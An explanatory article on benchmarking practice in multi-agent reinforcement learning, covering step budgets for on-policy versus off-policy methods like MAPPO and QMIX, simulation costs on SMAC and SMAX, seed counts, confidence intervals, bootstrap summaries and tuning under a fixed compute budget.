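Researchers can keep the advantages of flexible budgets and remove most of the risk by fixing the stopping rule in advance. For example, they could stop a method once its average score has risen by less than 2 points over the last 2 million steps, using the same 2-million-step window for every method. They could also choose the budgets with one set of seeds and report results from another. One much longer run per method would show whether an apparent plateau was real.

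### What researchers do now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 follow several conventions, and two 2025 benchmarks keep the tenfold rule. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025) trains teams of three agents on simulated hospital tasks and cites the 2021 benchmark's software for its budgets. *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) applies the rule to robots that must reach their goals without colliding. Its simulator runs up to 100,000 steps per second, so the extra 18 million steps add as little as three minutes of simulation.

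Other papers give on-policy methods a smaller allowance of extra steps. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives QMIX about 2 million steps on SMAC and MAPPO 10 million. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for single agents, gives PPO twice as many steps as SAC. Two measurements support this choice. PPO was still improving during the second million steps, and its longer run took no more time than SAC's on the same type of graphics card. These measurements are better evidence for the extra steps than a general statement about fast simulators.

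It is also common to train both kinds of method for the same number of steps. *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains every method on SMAX for 10 million steps, but uses 64 simulator copies for on-policy methods and 16 for off-policy ones. The off-policy methods also spend the first 10% of the run collecting data without learning. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) trains all methods for the same number of steps in each environment. It cites Papoudakis and colleagues for these step counts, although their final benchmark used different counts for on-policy and off-policy methods.

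| Study | Off-policy steps | On-policy steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skill-Aligned Fairness* | 2 million | 20 million | 10 |
| Pshenitsyn and colleagues | 2 million | 20 million | 10 |
| Wang and colleagues, V2X, most tasks | 0.75 or 1.5 million | 5 or 10 million | 6.7 |
| *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, SMAC | 2.05 million | 10 million | 4.9 |
| *RobustRLlib*, single agent | 1 million | 2 million | 2 |
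| *K-Level Policy Gradients*, SMAX | 10 million | 10 million | 1 |
| *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 10 or 40 million | 10 or 40 million | 1 |
| *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* | 5 to 100 million | 5 to 100 million | 1 |

These examples show that a score for MAPPO or QMIX is hard to interpret without its training budget. They don't establish which convention is most common, and nobody seems to have repeated Gorsane and colleagues' count for recent years.

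Software defaults probably influence the choice as much as published arguments do. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) introduced a library that runs nine algorithms, on-policy and off-policy, through a common interface. It outputs results in the format used by Gorsane and colleagues' reporting tools, but it doesn't build in their tenfold allowance. A single setting limits environment steps, which the library calls frames, for both kinds of method. The batch size, number of simulator copies and number of gradient steps have separate on-policy and off-policy settings.

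BenchMARL therefore encourages comparisons at equal steps, though data reuse and running time can differ widely. A user can instead limit the number of collection rounds, but methods that collect different amounts per round then get different numbers of steps, which is easy to overlook. By default, exploration ends after a third of the run, so a longer budget gives Q-learning more time to explore. This avoids the problem of QMIX's fixed 50,000-step exploration period.

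Hawili and colleagues describe a monthly tournament that retrains every entry on equal compute, but they set the training budgets in game steps. If game steps are the only limit, an entry that takes eight times as many gradient steps per game step as its rivals uses much more compute.

### What a useful report contains

A study can avoid most of these disputes by training every method to the largest budget its resources allow and plotting the same runs against both environment steps and hours on a named machine. Ye and colleagues do much of this for their model-based method, treating sample efficiency and training time separately and naming the graphics card. Both plots should use the same statistic over the same seeds, so that only the axis changes.

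A table can then give each method's scores at several budgets, such as 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 million steps, and the number of steps it needed to reach two or three fixed scores. If a method never reaches a score, the table should say "not reached". In the invented example, the off-policy method would be ahead up to 10 million steps and behind at 20 million, a reversal that can't be seen at a single budget. Every method should be tested at the same interval in steps, and its best policy should be chosen from the same number of candidates.

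Readers also need enough detail to work out why one method was faster or needed fewer steps:

- the reuse of each sample, with the batch size, epochs or gradient steps that determine it
- the number of simulator copies and agents, and whether a step means one joint move or one agent's action
- the processor and graphics card, and the time spent on simulating, choosing actions and updating
- the computation spent on tuning each method, and the budget for which the researchers tuned it.

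Training time should come from complete runs on the task itself. On *TABX*, the developers timed everything from simulation to optimisation, and MAPPO and IPPO finished sooner than QMIX and IQL. They mention replay buffers and mixing networks in describing the slower methods, but IQL has no mixing network, so mixing networks can't fully explain the delay. Separate timings for each part of training would show how much of the delay came from the buffer.

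Intermediate scores from a long run require almost no extra compute, but they are a fair guide to short runs only if the settings don't depend on the total run length. When settings do depend on it, as with exploration schedules and decaying learning rates, researchers who care about the short budget have to tune and train for it separately.

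## How many seeds, tasks and baselines can a study afford?

Every training run uses the full step budget, so the total number of simulation steps in a study is the number of steps per run multiplied by the number of seeds, tasks and methods. If on-policy methods get ten times as many steps as off-policy methods, each on-policy run needs ten times as much simulation. With a slow simulator, few research groups have the compute to do that and also run many seeds on many tasks, and whatever they leave out limits what they can conclude.

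### Simulation hours for one study

*JaxMARL* reports simulator speeds measured with agents that act at random. One copy of StarCraft II ran 2s3z, a battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, at 83 steps per second. The protocol of Gorsane and colleagues sets a budget of 2 million steps for off-policy methods and 20 million for on-policy methods, which would take 6.7 and 67 hours at that speed. It also recommends ten seeds per task, or 140 runs per method on the 14 maps of the original SMAC study.

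The table assumes that all 14 maps run as fast as the one named.

| Simulator and map | Steps per second | One run, 2 million steps | One run, 20 million steps | 140 runs, 2 million steps | 140 runs, 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 2s3z | 83 | 6.7 hours | 67 hours | 940 hours | 9,400 hours |
| StarCraft II, 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 21 hours | 206 hours | 2,900 hours | 28,800 hours |
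| SMAX, 2s3z, 10,000 copies | 2.7 million | 0.7 seconds | 7 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| SMAX, 27m_vs_30m, 10,000 copies | 190,000 | 11 seconds | 105 seconds | 25 minutes | 4.1 hours |

These hours don't include learning, tuning or testing. Testing as often as the protocol requires adds another 16% if battles last 50 steps. Running more copies of the game in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. On a 64-core machine with one copy per core, the 9,400 hours would take at least six days.

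The absolute times depend on the measured simulation speed. Papoudakis and colleagues measured 0.8 to 2.5 milliseconds per step on five other SMAC maps, using one core of a laptop. At their average speed, 140 runs would take about 130 hours for an off-policy method and 1,300 for an on-policy one, a seventh of the times for 2s3z. With either timing, one on-policy baseline uses as much simulation as ten off-policy ones.

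The SMAX times are a lower limit. With 10,000 copies, a run of 2 million steps ends after 200 steps per copy, which allows very few updates. In real training with fewer copies, JaxMARL's PPO took 10 minutes for 10 million steps on SMAX, and QMIX took an hour. If time grows in proportion to steps, 140 runs would take about 47 hours for PPO at 20 million steps and 28 hours for QMIX at 2 million, so PPO would take less than twice as long as QMIX for ten times as many steps.

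A graphics card can also train many seeds at once. JaxMARL finished 1,024 QMIX runs on an MPE task in 198 seconds, while the older PyMARL software needed 70 minutes for one run. The speedup is smaller on larger tasks, because every Q-learning run needs its own replay buffer in the card's memory.

A ranking on SMAX doesn't show how algorithms would rank on SMAC, though, because the two benchmarks differ. Eight of SMAX's 11 scenarios are based on SMAC maps, but SMAX leaves out medivacs (units that heal teammates) and rechargeable shields, and its scripted opponent is more capable. On SMAC's 27m_vs_30m, a random policy collects about half the maximum return just by doing damage, while in SMAX half of the return always depends on winning.

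### What 75 papers left out

When Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning, they also recorded how the researchers had run and reported their experiments.

| Practice | Papers, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Tested in only one environment, such as SMAC | 37 |
| Gave no measure of the spread between runs | 26 |
| Did not state the number of independent runs | 22 |
| Combined results across maps or environments | 8 |
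| Trained on-policy methods for 20 million steps and off-policy ones for 2 million | 2 |
| Used a statistical test | 1 |

Researchers usually ran 10 to 20 seeds on battles in the original StarCraft, but settled on about five after SMAC appeared. Gorsane and colleagues suggest that this may be because SMAC needs more computation.

The choice of baselines also limited how much training studies needed. QMIX appears in 35 of the papers, MADDPG in 25 and VDN in 23, and all three are off-policy. The most common on-policy baseline is COMA, in 22 papers. MAPPO appears in 10, partly because it was new. For several years, most published comparisons therefore set off-policy methods against COMA, which did badly on the harder SMAC maps. Only two papers followed the tenfold rule, which requires more training, before Gorsane and colleagues recommended it.

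Using fewer tasks can change how algorithms rank. Gorsane and colleagues showed this by reanalysing the original SMAC data, which has five runs per map for IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX. Over all 14 maps, QMIX beat VDN in both performance and sample efficiency. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common number and mix in published work, the two performed equally well and VDN was more sample-efficient. There are 3,003 ways to pick six maps out of 14, so a researcher who chooses the maps after seeing the results has many chances to find a favourable set.

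*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the count to 29 papers published between April and December 2022. About a third still seem to have given no measure of spread. The share reporting their number of test episodes fell from 75% in 2021 to 63%. Published scores for QMIX on the same map still differed widely. COMA and both A2C variants were no longer used as baselines, and MAPPO appeared in only about 16% of the papers. Researchers did use fewer easy SMAC maps, which saves computing time without losing much information, since nearly every method wins on them.

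Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026, and recent papers vary widely in how many seeds they use. *GARDEN* (2026), a study of automated reward design, trained ten seeds per condition on Overcooked and SMAX, all on one graphics card. *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes a new multi-agent method, used five.

*TANDEM* (2026) trained each method with only one seed. It cites a fixed computing budget, which it used for about 12,000 different training worlds instead of repeated runs. A statistical test then compared the trained policies on 100 new worlds. That test can show that one policy beats another, but not that the method behind it is better. If each method's results have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 14 points, regardless of the number of test worlds. *TANDEM* accordingly limits its conclusions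 to the one shared seed.

### Three seeds against ten

Suppose a method's win rate on one map has a standard deviation s of 10 points between seeds. The usual 95% confidence interval for its average is

average ± t × s / √n

where n is the number of seeds. The factor t allows for the fact that researchers have to estimate s from the same few runs. It is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.26 for ten.

| Seeds | 95% interval |
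|---|---|
| 3 | ± 24.8 points |
| 5 | ± 12.4 points |
| 10 | ± 7.2 points |
| 20 | ± 4.7 points |

The confidence interval is 3.5 times as wide with three seeds as with ten, and the fourth and fifth seeds account for more than half of the difference.

Tomilin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their single-agent safety benchmark, where they ran 20 seeds on eight tasks and compared the results with those from fewer seeds. Averaged over tasks, the interval shrank from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals of the competing methods overlapped for most of training, so their ranking was unclear. They chose ten seeds, which left an interval of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

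A rule of thumb gives the number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between two methods:

seeds per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / gap)²

On five SMACv2 maps, Zhong and colleagues found gaps of 3 to 9 points between QMIX and MAPPO, with standard deviations of up to 7. With a standard deviation of 7, detecting a gap of 9 points takes about ten seeds per method, and detecting a gap of 3 takes about 87. They ran at least three seeds. Many of the published single-map rankings of the two methods would therefore take more seeds to test than most studies can run.

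These formulas assume that results cluster around an average. In many tasks a run either finds the solution or doesn't, and three seeds are then even less reliable. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), in which language models write new single-agent algorithms, reports a large gain on a robot task that came from one successful seed out of three. Because of this problem, it used ten seeds on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Eight solved the task, with returns between −121 and −154, and two failed with −200. Three seeds drawn at random from those ten would include no failure 47% of the time, and their average could be anywhere from −122 to −185, compared with −145 for all ten.

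### Pooling runs across tasks

A study with 14 maps and five seeds has only five runs per map but 70 runs in total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) proposed tools that analyze all of a study's runs together. In *RLiable* (2021), a summary for a wider audience, Agarwal and Castro warned that the usual evaluation standards might give a false sense of fast progress while slowing real progress. Gorsane and colleagues made the tools part of their protocol, and Bettini and colleagues used them to compare BenchMARL's nine algorithms on three robot tasks with only three seeds each.

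The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of all runs. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes it as more robust to outliers while still using the data efficiently. A single extreme run can shift the mean. The median ignores almost everything except the middle score, so it varies more than the IQM from one experiment to the next.

The IQM ignores extremes, which is a drawback if failures matter. For the ten MountainCar runs, it drops the two best and the two worst and gives −135. The two worst are the only failures, so a method that fails in a fifth of its runs looks like one that never fails. The optimality gap counts failures, because it measures how far runs fall short of a chosen target on average, with no credit for exceeding it.

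The stratified bootstrap estimates how much a summary score would change if the researchers repeated the study with new seeds:

1. Rescale the scores on every task to a range from 0 to 1.
2. For each task, draw as many runs as it has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute the IQM of all the drawn runs.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

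Resampling runs separately for each task keeps every task equally represented, but the resulting intervals can be too narrow when there are few runs. With one task and three runs, there are only 27 possible draws, and one of them (3.7%) consists of the worst run three times. Because 3.7% exceeds the 2.5% cut off at each end of a 95% interval, the interval for the mean runs from the worst run to the best. If results are symmetric around the true average, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. Pooling many tasks reduces this problem because the errors on different tasks partly cancel.

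The rescaling in the first step makes the result depend on which baselines the study includes. Gorsane and colleagues set the lowest return on each task to 0 and the highest to 1. If two methods earn 18 and 19, they score 0 and 1. If the study adds a weak baseline that earns 9, the same two methods score 0.9 and 1. Adding or removing a baseline can therefore change the apparent gap between the other methods even when their runs stay the same.

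The probability of improvement avoids the rescaling. It is the chance that a random run of method X beats a random run of method Y on the same task, averaged over tasks. Suppose X wins 90%, 80% and 20% of its battles in three runs, and Y wins 70%, 60% and 50%. X is ahead in six of the nine pairs, so the probability is 67%, although the average win rates are close, at 63% and 60%. The measure doesn't include the size of each gap, so researchers need to report the scores too.

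When results are pooled across tasks, many tasks are more useful than many seeds. *Position* (2024), which argues that benchmarking is limited as a research tool, ran 50 seeds for each pair of algorithm and environment. It measured uncertainty by counting the algorithms whose confidence intervals overlapped with that of the top-ranked one, and adding environments reduced that uncertainty. But a pooled interval only covers chance variation between seeds on the chosen tasks. In the SMAC reanalysis, the bootstrap could not have shown that a different set of maps would give a different answer.

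### Tuning

Gorsane and colleagues ask researchers to tune all baselines with the same computing budget. This is hard to do when on-policy methods are allowed ten times as many steps as off-policy methods. At 83 steps per second, 500 hours of simulation is enough for 74 runs of 2 million steps but only seven of 20 million. With three seeds per setting, an off-policy method can try 24 settings and an on-policy method can try two. If both try 24, the on-policy search takes ten times as much simulation time.

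Hyperparameter searches are often larger than the final experiments. Papoudakis and colleagues allowed for 576 tuning runs per method on faster simulators. At StarCraft speed and 20 million steps per run, those would take 38,600 hours, four times as long as the 140 final runs. On SMAC they reduced the search to 16 combinations for Q-learning and 8 for A2C or PPO, pointing out that good SMAC settings for several of the methods were already public. Their IPPO still did far worse than the IPPO that Yu and colleagues trained, even on the map used for tuning, so the smaller search may have hurt the on-policy results.

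The larger search by Yu and colleagues has the opposite problem. Their published ranges allow 1,728 combinations for MAPPO. Running each for 10 million steps on one map would take 58,000 hours, or more than six years, with one copy of the game at 83 steps per second. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also has a large sweep, with software that generates 256 runs to test MAPPO's settings under different kinds of disturbance on one task with robot hands.

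Stopping weak settings early reduces the number of training steps a search needs. A search could start 16 settings, keep the best eight after 2.5 million steps, the best four after 5 million and the best two after 10 million, and train only those two to 20 million. That takes 100 million steps instead of 320 million. However, it can discard settings that start slowly and finish well. MAPPO followed that pattern on MMM2 when compared with QMIX.

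Choosing the best setting also inflates its score. Suppose 16 settings are equally good, with a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. Averages over three seeds then have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, and the best of the 16 will look about 10 points better than it is, on average. With two settings, the gap is only about 3 points. A larger search therefore inflates a method's score more, unless the researchers run the chosen setting again with new seeds and report only those results.

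### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a group wants to compare QMIX with MAPPO on SMAC and has 5,000 hours of simulation at 83 steps per second. The full design uses the protocol's budgets, 14 maps and ten seeds. It also includes the two small SMAC searches described above, with three seeds per setting. The cuts in the table are cumulative, starting with those that lose the least information.

| Cut | Hours left | Claim that the cut rules out |
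|---|---|---|
| None | 14,200 | – |
| Test every 50,000 steps instead of every 10,000 | 12,600 | Fine detail in the learning curves |
| Train MAPPO for 10 million steps instead of 20 million | 7,000 | What MAPPO reaches with longer training |
| Run five seeds instead of ten | 4,100 | Small differences on single maps |
| Use six maps instead of 14 | 2,400 | A ranking for SMAC as a whole |
| Use published settings without tuning | 1,200 | That either method is better when tuned |
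| Drop MAPPO | 200 | Any comparison between on-policy and off-policy learning |

The first three cuts bring the study within budget. MAPPO's shorter run is a reasonable risk on SMAC, where it matched QMIX on most maps within 10 million steps, but it would be a poor choice for the warehouse. The group would have about 900 hours left, enough to extend QMIX's final runs from 2 million to 5 million steps. The longer runs would show whether QMIX had stopped improving and allow a comparison at equal steps over more of training.

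This order cuts seeds before maps because the aim is an overall comparison, and pooling 14 maps with five seeds each gives 70 runs per method. A group that wants to explain what happens on one map should do the reverse and keep ten or more seeds on that map, but then it can't draw conclusions about the others. Either way, the group should choose the maps before the first run and publish the list.

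The last row shows why studies so often omit on-policy baselines. Dropping MAPPO from an already reduced study saves five sixths of the remaining hours, a larger share than any other single cut. The group could instead keep MAPPO but train it for 2 million steps, like QMIX. The two methods together would then need about 400 hours, and the group could still report which one learns more from the same small amount of experience, though not which is better after full training.

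With 1,000 hours or less, switching to a faster simulator is better than cutting the design further. The full design of ten seeds, all 11 scenarios and both methods takes roughly 60 hours on one graphics card in SMAX, before tuning. The only drawback is that the group can't compare its scores with published SMAC results. JaxMARL's recommended set for cooperative methods also includes Hanabi with two to five players. At 450 minutes per PPO run, ten seeds for each number of players would take 300 hours, about five times as long as the SMAX comparison of both methods. Hanabi is therefore the first part of that set to drop, though without it the study can't support claims about games in which players must infer what their teammates know.
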